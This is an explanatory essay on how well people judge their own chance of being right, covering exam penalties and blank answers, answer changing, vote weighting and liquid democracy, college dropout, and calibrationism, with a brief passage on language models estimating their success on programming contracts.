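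Ruth, for example, said 90% on five answers and got four right, and said 60% on another five and got two right. If her real chances were 80% and 40%, and each error loses one mark, the threshold for answering is 50%. Ruth answers everything and scores 6 − 4 = 2. If she had left the second five blank, she would have scored 4 − 1 = 3. Her overconfidence about the first five did no harm, because 90% and 80% are both above the threshold. Her overconfidence about the second five lowered her expected score by 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2 marks per question. If each error had lost only a quarter of a mark, neither overestimate would have lowered her expected score.

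Overconfidence is therefore fairly harmless on exams with a low threshold, where students lose more by underestimating their chances, but it does more harm than underconfidence when penalties are harsh.

The rule also assumes that a student wants the highest average mark. A student who only wants to pass, and is sure of already having just enough marks, may sensibly leave the remaining questions blank.

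### Blanks on a true-or-false exam

Scott Alexander's *Shut Up And Guess* describes a set of final exams that each had 150 true-or-false questions and deducted half a mark per error. Answering raised a student's mark on average if their chance of being right was above one third, so even a blind guess gained a quarter of a mark on average. A student's preferred answer to a true-or-false question always seems at least 50% likely to them, so no student aiming for the highest average mark had a reason to choose "don't know".

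Alexander's classmates chose "don't know" anyway. One friend chose it 30 times, giving up an expected 7.5 marks, or 5% of the total. Alexander explained the calculation to about five friends between exams, and none of them changed their approach. Some thought the mathematics must be wrong or didn't apply to real life. Others worried that all 30 guesses might be wrong, although 30 blind guesses would lose marks overall only about 2% of the time.

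Alexander blames loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and thinks the friends came up with their other reasons afterwards. One friend objected on principle that exams should measure knowledge rather than luck, but guessed freely on a later exam that had no penalty for wrong answers.

This anecdote involves only a few people, but we can check whether loss aversion is strong enough to explain it. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. At that ratio, a blind guess on Alexander's exam would feel worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.25, or about −0.06 marks, which is just enough to discourage guessing. If we also include their estimate of how people distort probabilities, a student would need to be about 60% sure before answering. Alexander cites a similar calculation that gives about 79% for true-or-false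 exams that deduct a full mark.

So loss aversion could explain why students left a question blank when they had only a pure guess or a weak hunch, but not when they thought their answer was 70% likely to be right. The explanation also holds only if students treat each question as a separate gamble. Someone who considered all 30 guesses together would see that they were very unlikely to lose marks overall.

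Some experimental evidence suggests that the form of the penalty matters. *Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2016) cites an experiment by Espinosa, Gardeazabal and colleagues, which found that deducting marks for errors has a different effect from giving marks for blanks, because of risk aversion. Alexander's friends may also have done what they thought the examiners wanted. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (Budescu and Bar-Hillel, 1993) notes that exams with penalties usually come with instructions that discourage guessing.

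### Answering the same test twice

When a student leaves a question blank, we can't tell whether they thought their chance of being right was too low or just didn't want to risk it. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) devised a way to separate the two. In their model, a person finds the best answer they can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that chance reaches a threshold they have set, which should depend on the penalty.

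In the experiment, 71 students in Haifa took the same test of 60 general-knowledge questions twice. About half wrote their own answers, and the rest chose from five options. The first time, students had to answer every question and state their chance of being right on each. The second time, they could leave blanks, and they earned one shekel for each right answer. Some lost one shekel per error and others lost ten. The first round measured how well the students knew which of their answers were right, and the second measured how sure they had to be before they would risk an answer.

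| | Wrote answers | Chose from five |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, first round | 50% | 67% |
| Share correct, first round | 47% | 64% |
| Gamma between confidence and being right | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Gamma between confidence and choosing to answer | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Share correct among answers given, penalty of 1 | 76.4% | 84.4% |
| Share correct among answers given, penalty of 10 | 88.1% | 91.1% |

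Students relied almost entirely on their confidence when deciding which questions to answer. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that the students trusted their confidence more than its accuracy warranted, presumably because they had nothing better to go by.

How much they could gain from leaving blanks depended on resolution. A student might get half of the 60 questions right, with real chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and know the chance for each question. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer loses one, this student can expect zero marks from answering everything but 15 from answering only when the chance is above 50%. A student who also gets half right but, like Daniel, gives every answer the same estimate can expect zero whether or not they leave blanks.

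When a wrong answer cost one shekel, the Haifa students were generally sensible about what to leave blank. The published averages imply that only about one in five of the answers they withheld would have been right, and they needed a 50% chance of being right to make answering worthwhile.

Students adjusted too little to the penalty of ten. It raised the chance of being right above which answering was worthwhile from 50% to 91%, but the average number of answers fell only from 30.9 to 26.9. To break even, students needed about 91% of their answers to be right. Those who chose from five options just managed this, and those who wrote their own answers fell slightly short. Some students would have scored higher by leaving the whole test blank.

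Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay for a loss, so a student who expected to finish below zero had nothing to lose by answering more questions, even though doing so looks reckless. The students facing the harsher penalty also happened to know slightly more, which gave them more answers worth risking. They got 57.3% right in the first round, compared with 52.5% for the others.

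### Too many blanks under ordinary penalties

With the milder penalties common in exams, students are more often too cautious. In *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013), students at the University of Southampton answered every question and put each answer in one of two columns. Answers under "go for points" earned or lost marks, and answers under "guess" counted as blanks. Because the researchers could see the answers students had chosen not to risk, they could estimate how many blanks would have given each student the best score.

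| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Type of question | True or false | Two options | Four options |
| Marks lost per error | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Answers left out | 32% | 24% | 27% |
| Best share to leave out | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| Score obtained | 43% | 54% | 55% |
| Score if all answers had counted | 45% | 58% | 59% |

In all three experiments, students left out more than twice as many answers as they should have. In the second and third, they would have scored about 4 percentage points higher if every answer had counted. The difference in the first was too small to be reliable.

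Arnold and colleagues call this underconfidence, by which they mean that students left too many blanks. That can happen even if students judge their chances correctly, and the second experiment suggests that it did. Students rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The answers they left out had an average rating of 57%, and 57% of those answers were right. By their own estimates, students could expect to gain 2 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 0.14 marks from each answer they withheld, so they seem to have known their chances and been too cautious. The average rating comes from only 15 of the 48 students, because the analysis needed people with right and wrong answers in both columns on every test, so the match may be partly luck.

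Practice with the marking scheme doesn't reliably correct this. In an earlier study, Higham and Arnold followed a psychology class through three exams with penalties. Students left out 25% of their answers on average, when 10% would have been best, and the gap hardly changed between exams. That class also received a quarter of a mark for right answers placed under "guess", which made some caution sensible. With a penalty of a third of a mark, the bonus raised the threshold for answering from 25% to about 31%. But Higham's *No Special K!* (2007) used questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and found similar caution without a bonus, according to Arnold and colleagues.

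### Should students simply answer everything?

Budescu and Bar-Hillel show that under the usual penalties, a rational student who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a question blank. If a question has four options, the student must think at least one of them has a 25% or higher chance of being correct, and at 25% answering has the same expected score as leaving a blank.

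Arnold and colleagues dispute the advice to answer everything. After each test in the first two experiments, they told students the best number of answers to leave out and had them move answers between the columns until they reached it. Average scores rose to 48% in the first experiment and 61% in the second, both about 3 points higher than if all answers had counted. In the second experiment, the answers that students still left out were right only 41% of the time, which is less than half, so leaving them out was the right decision.

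However, the researchers had calculated the best number of blanks from each student's results on the same test, which a student in a real exam doesn't have. The method would tend to recommend more blanks if a student's least certain answers happened to be wrong, and fewer if they happened to be right. The answers that remained under "guess" could therefore be worse than chance even if every one had been a coin toss.

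The third experiment avoided the problem by basing the advice for the second test on results from the first. Students who followed it scored better than they had with their own choice of blanks, but their scores were not significantly different from what they would have got by answering everything. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the lower penalty. Hindsight in the first two experiments could also explain why their results were different. Until someone separates these explanations, answering everything looks like good advice for students who face the usual penalty and want the highest average mark.

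The advice about blanks had some lasting effect. On a third test, without further guidance, the students who had received it left fewer questions blank than before, though still too many. Small gains in marks can also raise a student's rank considerably. Across the three experiments, if only one student had received such advice, that student would have risen by an average of 11 percentiles.

Some students benefit more than others from being allowed to leave blanks. Students with better resolution tended to rank higher when everyone left blank the number of answers that gave them their best score than when all answers counted, and students with poorer resolution tended to rank lower. An exam with penalties therefore partly tests how well students can tell which of their answers are right, as well as their knowledge of the subject.

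### Caution on a national entrance exam

Caution seems to have hurt candidates much less on the Turkish university entrance exam. Akyol and colleagues studied results from 2002, and their main analysis covered 9,273 first-time candidates in the social science track. Each section had 45 questions with five options each, and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a mark, so the threshold for answering was 20%.

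The data contained only total scores for each section, but the distribution of those scores shows that many students left no blanks. If a student answers every question, replacing one wrong answer with a right one raises the score by 1.25 marks, so the possible scores for students with no blanks are 1.25 marks apart. Those scores were much more common than the ones in between.

Akyol and colleagues built a model to estimate how cautious the others were. In the model, a student gets an impression of each option, works out how likely each one is to be right, and answers if the best option's chance is above a personal cutoff. They found the abilities and cutoffs that best reproduced the pattern of scores. The cutoffs were about 21% or 22% for the students with the lowest predicted results and about 26% or 27% for those with the highest. Weak students had good reason to take risks, because a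 score below 105 barred them from applying to any programme.

By the formula for marks lost to a misjudgment, a student of average ability with a cutoff of 27.5% would lose only about 0.23 of the 45 marks. The loss is small because few answers have between a 20% and a 27.5% chance of being right, and even an answer with a 27.5% chance gains only 1.25 × 0.075, or about 0.09 marks, on average.

The cutoffs are an imperfect measure of caution, though, because the model assumes that students judge their chances correctly. Suppose a student thinks an answer has an 18% chance of being right when it really has 26%, and leaves it blank. The model will treat this student as cautious rather than underconfident. Overconfidence could also hide caution, since a student who wants to be 30% sure but overestimates every chance by 10 points will answer when the real chance is 20%. The Turkish data can show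 that most students lost little by leaving questions blank, but not how well they knew their chances.

The students had also prepared hard for an exam that largely decided their university place, and would have known its marking rule well. That may be why they came much closer to the best strategy than the Southampton volunteers.

Researchers disagree about whether exams should have penalties. Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, combined a standard model of exam performance with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. In their model, any penalty lowers students' marks by more than it should, especially for students who dislike risk or losses. It also makes scores a more biased and more variable measure of ability. Akyol and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. In their simulations, raising the penalty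 from a quarter of a mark to a full mark worked about as well for identifying the strongest students as lengthening each section from 45 questions to 70.

The two studies probably disagree because their models assume different levels of caution in students. Penalties reduce the effect of lucky guesses on scores, but they also make scores depend partly on how cautious each student is. If caution varies as little as Akyol and colleagues estimate, the reduction in luck outweighs the added effect of caution. Neither study establishes how much caution varies in general, because Budescu and Bo's results come from a model, and the Turkish estimates depend on students judging their chances correctly.

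### Do women leave more blanks than men?

If women are more cautious than men with the same knowledge, penalties will lower women's scores more. The Turkish results show a small difference of this kind. Among students with good predicted scores, for example, the cutoff was 27.4% for women and 26.2% for men. Women made up 39.9% of the top 5% of scorers, and Akyol and colleagues estimate that removing the penalty would have raised this only to 40.2%. Women were about 44% of all candidates, so most of the gap among top scorers had other causes.

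Other studies have found larger effects. In 2012, Daniel Tannenbaum attributed 40% of the gender gap in SAT scores to women's greater dislike of risk. His estimate relied on questions with fewer options carrying a higher penalty for wrong answers. Akyol and colleagues object that this method assumes changing the number of options affects strong and weak students equally. When they applied it to two simulated groups that differed in ability but not in caution, it wrongly indicated a difference in caution.

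Katherine Baldiga ran a laboratory experiment to test whether women skip questions because they have less confidence, dislike risk, or react differently to pressure. As Akyol and colleagues summarize the results, neither confidence nor pressure seemed to matter much. Women still skipped more questions after Baldiga allowed for their attitudes to risk, and people who skipped more did worse than others with the same knowledge. These results suggest that poor self-knowledge is not the cause. Baldiga suggested that women might mind giving a wrong answer more than men do. But the experiment had only about 400 observations and low stakes.

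In 2020, the same economist, now publishing as Katherine Coffman, and David Klinowski studied what happened when Chile removed penalties for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. The change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions and narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high scorers. So the small effect in Turkey may not apply elsewhere. Akyol and colleagues also note that Turkish students were confident enough to answer most questions and that other exams might differ.

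Letting people express partial confidence may avoid the problem. In *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2024) used Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern from eight options. Earlier research had tended to find lower scores for women. When people could instead report how confident they were in each possible answer, and were paid more for accurate reports, women did much better than men. Harrison and colleagues also argue that women's "do not know" answers to questions about finance aren't evidence that they are afraid to answer. Someone who is 40% sure can't show that by either answering or leaving a blank, and people with the same knowledge may choose differently.

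### Changing an answer

Students also use their estimates when they decide whether to change an answer. If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong one loses c marks, switching from an answer with chance p of being right to one with chance q gains (1 + c)(q − p) marks on average. The student should therefore switch whenever the alternative seems more likely to be right, whatever the penalty.

Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, report that virtually all the research finds that most answer changes are from wrong to right. Many students still believe they should trust their first instinct. Kruger and colleagues think this belief survives partly because people blame themselves more for changing a right answer than for keeping a wrong one, and so remember those changes better.

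Changing answers helps in high-stakes exams too. Sparks (2015), in *Assessment Report Roundup*, describes a study of more than 17,000 sections of the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for admission to postgraduate courses. On the quantitative part, 83% of test-takers who changed answers improved their score. But people choose which answers to change, presumably when they notice a mistake or remember something new. Their success doesn't show that they would gain by changing answers they had decided to keep.

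*The instinct fallacy* (Couchman, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reports two studies of students' decisions to change or keep their answers on real multiple-choice exams. In the first, undergraduates marked each original answer as "known" or "guess" and noted whether they had changed it. In the second, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Both changing and keeping answers led to significantly more right answers than wrong ones overall, and the confidence students recorded at the time predicted which was the better choice. In the first study, answers that students had marked as guesses and kept were wrong more than half the time, according to Couchman's article in The Conversation.

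Students' beliefs after the exam were much less accurate. Although their own changes had mostly helped, a large majority said that a first choice was more likely to be right than a revised one, and even more said that a teacher had told them so. Their beliefs about how the whole exam had gone also predicted their results poorly. A written rating preserves a feeling that students would otherwise forget by the time they come back to the question.

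Richmond concludes in *The First Instinct Fallacy* that teachers should encourage students to change answers when their confidence is low. That goes further than the evidence. Suppose a student thinks the four options have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of being right, and has chosen the first. That answer is probably wrong, but switching to the next best would lower the chance of being right from 40% to 30%. Low confidence is a good reason to look at the question again, but the student should change the answer only if another option now seems more likely.

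## What happens to theories that assume people know their own chance of being right?

In the model that Akyol and colleagues fitted to the Turkish entrance exam, every student knows exactly how likely each answer is to be right. Theories of voting, study choice and rational belief often assume something similar, but many of them would still work if people knew less. Suppose a student's real chances of answering four questions correctly are 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. The table shows what the student might believe under three versions of the assumption.

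| Question | Exact knowledge | Unbiased but noisy estimates | Correct ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 99% |
| B | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| C | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| D | 30% | 20% | 85% |
| Expected number right | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

A student with noisy estimates forecasts the total correctly because the errors cancel, but thinks B is the question they are most likely to get right when it is actually A. A student who knows only the ranking correctly picks A but expects to get nearly everything right. The ranking is enough if an exam lets students choose which questions to answer. If wrong answers lose marks, students also need to know which of their chances are above the threshold for answering. With a threshold of 50%, a student who knew only the ranking would answer D when they should leave it blank.

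People are usually more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but their average confidence is often higher or lower than the share of answers they get right. This bias matters much less for a theory that needs only a rough ranking of answers than for one that needs unbiased estimates.

### Weighing votes by accuracy

Suppose the three members of a quiz team disagree about a question with two possible answers. One member is right 90% of the time on such questions and the others 60%. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best way to combine such votes, assuming that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that members make their mistakes independently. Each vote gets the weight

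w = ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the voter's chance of being right, and the group chooses the answer with the larger total weight.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A vote from someone with chance p of being right multiplies the odds of that answer by p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The expert's vote multiplies the odds by 9, and the other two votes multiply them by 1.5 each, or 2.25 together. If both disagree with the expert, the expert's answer is still four times as likely to be right as theirs.

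The team should therefore always follow the expert, but the 90% figure may be based only on the expert's own claim. The table shows how often the team would be right if the claim were true, and how often it would be right if the self-declared expert were no better than the others.

| | Follow the self-declared expert | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy 90% | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Real accuracy 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% |

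Compared with majority vote, deferring raises the team's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points if the claim is true and lowers it by 4.8 if it is false, so it helps on average if the claim is true more than 4.8/(10.8 + 4.8), or about 31%, of the time. Even fairly unreliable claims can meet that standard. In the classic general-knowledge experiments, people who said they had a 90% chance of being right were right about 75% of the time. An equal mix of true and false claims would produce the same figure, and the team would then be right 75% of the time by deferring and 72% by majority vote.

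People who volunteer for the role of expert may be worse than average at judging themselves, even if the group's estimates are right on average. If ten people each have a 60% chance of being right, and five say 50% and five say 70%, the volunteers will probably come from the five who said 70%.

This theory requires more than a correct ranking of the team's members. If the best member were right 65% of the time, the ranking would be the same, but the team would do better by simple majority vote (67.2%) than by following that member. The best member should overrule the other two only if right more than 69% of the time.

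However, the theory doesn't require exact knowledge, because multiplying every weight by the same number never changes the decision. Suppose everyone exaggerates as in the scale model of Winman and colleagues, so that a person with a 75% chance says 90% and a person with a 60% chance says 69%. This doubles every weight, so the group makes the same choices as it would with accurate figures. Overconfidence does harm only when some people exaggerate more than others, and even then the harm can be small. If a person with a 75% chance says 90%, and four others with a 60% chance say 60%, the group will always follow the overconfident member and be right 75% of the time. It would be right 76.3% of the time with the correct weights and 73.4% with a simple majority.

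The assumption that people make mistakes independently may be a bigger problem. On Koriat's misleading questions, the majority was wrong and more confident than the minority, so weighting votes by confidence would have increased the wrong answer's lead.

### Handing your vote to someone else

In liquid democracy, people can vote on an issue themselves or delegate their vote to someone else, who can also pass it on. The German Pirate Party used such a system. Supporters hope that people who know little about an issue will delegate to people who know more, which requires voters to have some idea of their own accuracy.

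Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018), in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, treat this as a game in which voting takes effort and delegating takes none. Each player tries to maximize the accuracy of their vote minus the effort they spend. Suppose Maya would vote correctly 80% of the time and Tom 70%, that they want the same outcome, and that the effort of working out how to vote lowers each one's payoff by 0.15. The table gives Maya's payoff and then Tom's. If they delegate to each other, nobody decides, and each gets the accuracy of a coin toss.

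| | Tom votes | Tom delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Maya votes | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.80 |
| Maya delegates | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither player would gain by changing their choice alone. In one, Maya votes for both of them, and in the other, Tom does. So the less accurate person may end up voting even when both know their exact chances of being right. Maya's overconfidence could even help. If she thought she was right 90% of the time, she would always prefer to vote, and Tom would delegate to her. But if Tom thought he was right 97% of the time, he would always vote, and Maya would delegate to him even though he is less accurate.

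Bloembergen and colleagues prove that a stable outcome always exists when each voter has a fixed best option, even if the voter doesn't know which option that is. Their proof assumes that voters act as if they know everyone's accuracy, including their own. In their simulations, voters know only the accuracies of their neighbours in a social network.

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) assumes much less self-knowledge. In its confidence-based model, more competent people are less likely to delegate their vote, and those who delegate choose someone at random. Suppose half of a group are right 70% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. If 20% of the better half and 60% of the weaker half delegate, those who still vote are right 63.3% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the whole group. If the weaker half were so overconfident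 that these delegation rates were reversed, the average among those who vote would fall to 56.7%.

The theory needs only a rough ranking of different people, rather than of one person's answers. But people's general self-ratings predict their performance only weakly.

Delegation may raise the average accuracy of those who vote but still make the group less accurate, because fewer people vote. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. If they all delegated to one expert who is right 90% of the time, the group would be right only 90% of the time. Anson Kahng and colleagues proved that when people can delegate only to their neighbours in a network, no delegation rule can be harmless in every large group and also helpful in some, even if people always delegate to someone more competent. Halpern and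 colleagues get a more favourable result by letting people delegate to anyone, which makes it unlikely that one person will collect too many votes.

*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing everyone's average accuracy may not be enough to delegate well when new information arrives after people have delegated. Suppose a coming public report is equally likely to be sound or misleading. A fifth of a large electorate will be right 95% of the time if the report is sound but only 35% of the time if it is misleading, while everyone else will be right 60% of the time in either case. The minority has the higher average accuracy, 65%. But if everyone else delegates to them, the group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the report is misleading, whereas if everyone votes, the majority will almost certainly be right in both cases.

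### Delegation when people know their accuracy, and when they don't

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), 300 people, mostly students, voted in groups on which of two boxes held a prize. The computer gave each person a hint and told them exactly how likely it was to be right. Publicly identified experts got hints that were right 70% of the time, and everyone else's were right 50% to 70% of the time. Non-experts could delegate their vote to a random expert in some groups and abstain in others. The table shows the theoretical results if everyone makes the best use of each option.

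| | 5 people, 1 expert | 15 people, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Group right if everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Group right with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Delegate only if your hint is below | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| Group right with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Abstain only if your hint is below | 58.0% | 58.1% |

Someone whose hint is right 60% of the time should therefore vote, even though they know the expert is better. If everyone else in a group of five delegates to the expert, the expert decides alone and is right 70% of the time, which is less often than a majority of all five would be.

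People with weaker hints delegated more, but participants overall delegated two to three and a half times as often as the theory recommends. They abstained about as often as they should have. The differences in the groups' accuracy were too small to be reliable, so Mooers and colleagues used the data to simulate each experiment 100,000 times. They looked only at decisions where delegation and majority voting gave different answers. Majority voting was right more often in 70% of the simulated experiments with groups of five and 67% of those with groups of fifteen.

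Poor self-knowledge can't explain this, because participants knew their exact chances. They seem to have compared their own hint with the expert's and forgotten what the group would lose. The numbers may have encouraged that comparison, so Mooers and colleagues ran a second experiment without them.

This time, 550 people recruited online saw 300 moving dots for one second and judged whether a small share of them was drifting left or right. They then chose to vote in the group decision or, depending on the condition, to delegate or abstain. The experts were the top fifth of participants on recent trials. Participants had seen their scores from six practice blocks, but nobody told them their chance of being right.

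On average, people were right 59% of the time on the easier version and 56% on the harder one. Their accuracy in a block of 20 trials barely predicted whether they would vote. On the easier version, somebody who was right 70% of the time would have delegated or abstained only about 2 percentage points less often than somebody who was right 50% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. People again delegated much more often than they abstained. When delegation and majority voting disagreed, majority voting was right more often than delegation in at least 87% of the simulated experiments at every group size.

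These results seem to count against any theory in which less accurate people delegate more, but the measure of accuracy was poor. Luck typically shifts a person's score over 20 trials by about 11 percentage points, which would hide much of any real relationship. The comparison was also between blocks, so it can't show whether people delegated on the trials they were most likely to get wrong.

Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, found better self-knowledge in six experiments with 168 people who already knew others in their group. Participants saw the topic of a set of yes-or-no questions and chose whether to answer the set or delegate it to a particular person. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare liquid democracy with majority voting. Less competent people delegated more often, and people were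 more likely to choose competent delegates. Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy was more likely to find the right answer overall. Mooers and colleagues point out that the data were few and the improvement was not statistically significant.

Delegation probably worked better in these experiments because people know from experience whether they follow football or have read much history, and they may know the same about their friends, whereas hardly anyone knows whether they are better than others at seeing which way dots drift.

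### Learning ability from grades

Some economic theories treat going to college as partly an experiment. Students enrol with some idea of how well they will do, learn more from their grades, and leave if their prospects no longer justify staying. Researchers who have no data on students' beliefs often assume that those beliefs are right on average for each type of student.

In *Learning about academic ability and the college drop-out decision*, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner studied students at Berea College in Kentucky, which takes students mainly from low-income families and charges no tuition. Just before their first classes in 2001, students stated the chance that their grade average would fall within each of several ranges. Among 325 students, the mean expectation was 3.22 on a four-point scale, and the mean first-semester result was 2.88. Students with high school grades in the top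 third were almost exactly right on average, while those in the bottom third overestimated by 0.66. About 70% of the overall error came from overestimating ability, and most of the rest came from students expecting to study more than they did. Students also put their chance of graduating at 86% on average, when about 60% of entrants graduate.

Unbiased expectations are therefore a bad assumption for the weaker students in this college. The theory could still work if these students corrected their beliefs quickly. The table covers the 90 students whose first grades had fallen furthest below their expectations and who stayed for the year.

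| | Average expected | Average achieved |
|---|---|---|
| First semester | 3.26 | 2.06 |
| Second semester | 2.93 | 2.43 |

The first gap overstates the students' misjudgment, because those with the most disappointing grades were also more likely to have had bad luck. But they were still half a grade point too optimistic in the second semester. They attributed 55% of the first gap to studying too little and 27% to poor ability or preparation, whereas Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner estimate that the real figures were 28% and 46%. The students also planned to study nearly four hours a day in the second semester but studied about three, as before.

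What students learned about their grades strongly predicted whether they left. Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner calculate that the drop-out rate between the first and second years would have been 41% lower, at 7.5% instead of 12.7%, if students had not learned this. But the calculation assumes that students kept their original expectations and also got the grades they expected, so part of the reduction comes from assuming better grades than students actually got.

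The study also shows a problem with guessing students' beliefs from their records. Students' reported beliefs helped predict who would leave, even after allowing for grades. When the researchers instead used the beliefs that a well-informed student with the same record should have had, the predictions were no better than with grades alone. This test was imprecise, because the substituted beliefs were calculated partly from the same grades.

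### Double or quits

People can wrongly decide to continue when they misjudge how much harder the next stage will be. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, tested this with 410 people in Paris and Montreal who solved anagrams at up to three levels. Anyone who passed the easy training level could stop with €10 or try the middle level, which paid €14 for success and €4 for failure. Those who succeeded could stop with €14 or try the third level, which paid €26 for success and €11 for failure.

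On the training level, people put their chance of success at 77% on average, and 87% passed. On the middle level, they were badly overconfident. In the two groups with no choice of route, people who decided to continue put their chance of success at 60% and 56%, but only 31% and 43% succeeded.

The next table groups all participants by how fast they solved the first anagrams. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows what each group would have earned if everyone who passed the training level had stopped there.

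| Speed | Chose to continue | Of these, passed the middle level | Average earnings | Earnings if all had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest third | 91% | 47% | €11.70 | €9.80 |
| Middle third | 81% | 24% | €7.70 | €9.20 |
| Slowest third | 54% | 9% | €6.00 | €8.00 |

Slower people were less likely to continue, so people's choices partly reflected how their chances compared with others'. But they also needed to know whether their own chance was high enough. Even someone certain of winning the €26 after passing the middle level needed a 27% chance of passing it to gain, on average, by continuing. The slowest third had a far lower chance, yet more than half of those who could continue did.

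Lévy-Garboua and colleagues calculate that 190 people would have earned the most on average by planning to stop, but that 159 of them stated chances before starting that made continuing look worthwhile. The published success rates count people who stopped as having failed the later levels, which makes low scorers' overconfidence look somewhat worse than it was. For example, the published rate for the slowest third on the middle level is 4%, compared with 9% among those who tried it. People may also have continued because they enjoyed the challenge, so misjudging their chances may not explain all of the lost money.

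People were also poor at anticipating difficulty. On one route, the last two levels were equally hard, so anyone who passed the middle level had good reason to expect to pass the top one. But before starting the middle level, people on this route gave themselves a 60% chance of passing it and only a 43% chance at the top level. They judged the difficulty better once they reached the top level, and 95% of those who passed the middle level continued.

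In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave language models a similar choice. Each model received nine programming contracts in turn, estimated its chance of completing each one, and chose whether to accept it. A model earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, so accepting made money on average only if its real chance was above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. All the models overestimated their chances, but their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. After a few contracts, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned considerably more, mainly by accepting fewer, though they had become only slightly better at telling which ones they could complete. The newest models tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025, and later models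 may behave differently.

### Can a rational person stay wrong about their ability?

Experience doesn't necessarily give people unbiased beliefs, even if they reason perfectly. In Lemoine (2018), *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, people who think they have more ability try harder, and how much they learn from a result depends on how hard they tried.

Suppose two students both have a true ability of 2. One was lucky on a first test and believes their ability is 3, while the other was unlucky and believes it is 1. On a second test, each puts in effort equal to their estimate, and the result equals effort times ability, plus luck. If luck varies by the same amount at every level of effort, a result earned with more effort is better evidence of ability. With typical values for the uncertainty, an average second result lowers the overconfident student's estimate to 2.3 but raises the underconfident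 student's only to 1.2. Their average estimate is now 1.75, which is too low, although both followed Bayes' rule.

The bias reverses if people believe that trying harder makes results depend much more on luck. Overconfident people then learn little from their failures, because they attribute them to chance. In both cases, beliefs approach the truth only after very many results.

Lemoine's model isn't evidence that students learn this way, but it shows that economists can't assume people have unbiased beliefs just because they are rational and have had some practice. It also suggests why underconfidence might last, since a student who has given up on mathematics will see few results that could change their mind.

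### Should confidence match expected reliability?

Calibrationism is the philosophical view that a rational person's confidence should match their expected reliability. Suppose a tired doctor feels 95% sure of a dose but knows that equally tired doctors get only 70% of such doses right. Under calibrationism, the doctor should be 70% confident. Roger White (2009) compares this to using oneself as a thermometer. People trust a thermometer only as far as they think it is accurate, and perhaps they should trust their own judgments the same way.

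The rule doesn't require people to know their reliability exactly. A student who thinks their reliability on a kind of question is equally likely to be 90% or 60% should be 75% confident, the average of the two. But a student who overestimates their reliability can follow the rule perfectly and still be overconfident.

It is also unclear which answer the confidence should go to. Suppose a student who is right 80% of the time misreads a graph and chooses B, although the graph clearly supports A. If the rule applies to the student's own judgment, the student should be 80% confident in B, so a careless mistake gets high confidence. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz (2015) defend a version called Evidential Calibration, in which the confidence goes to the answer the evidence supports, so the student should be 80% confident in A. Miriam Schoenfield (2015) argues that calibrationists face a dilemma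 between these two versions. The evidence-based version avoids rewarding bad reasoning, but a student who has misread the graph can't use it, and calibrationists wanted such a rule largely to guide people who may have made a mistake.

Yoaav Isaacs (2021) objects that calibrationism ignores base rates, meaning how common each answer is to begin with. Suppose 90% of the statements on a true-or-false test are true, and a student judges both true and false statements correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 statements, the student will call 8 of the 10 false ones false, but also 18 of the 90 true ones.

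| The student answers | Times | Times right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 74 | 72 | 97% |
| False | 26 | 8 | 31% |
| All answers | 100 | 80 | 80% |

A student who is 80% confident in every answer has no bias over the whole test, but that confidence is badly wrong for "true" answers and "false" answers considered separately. When the student first judges a statement false, it is still probably true.

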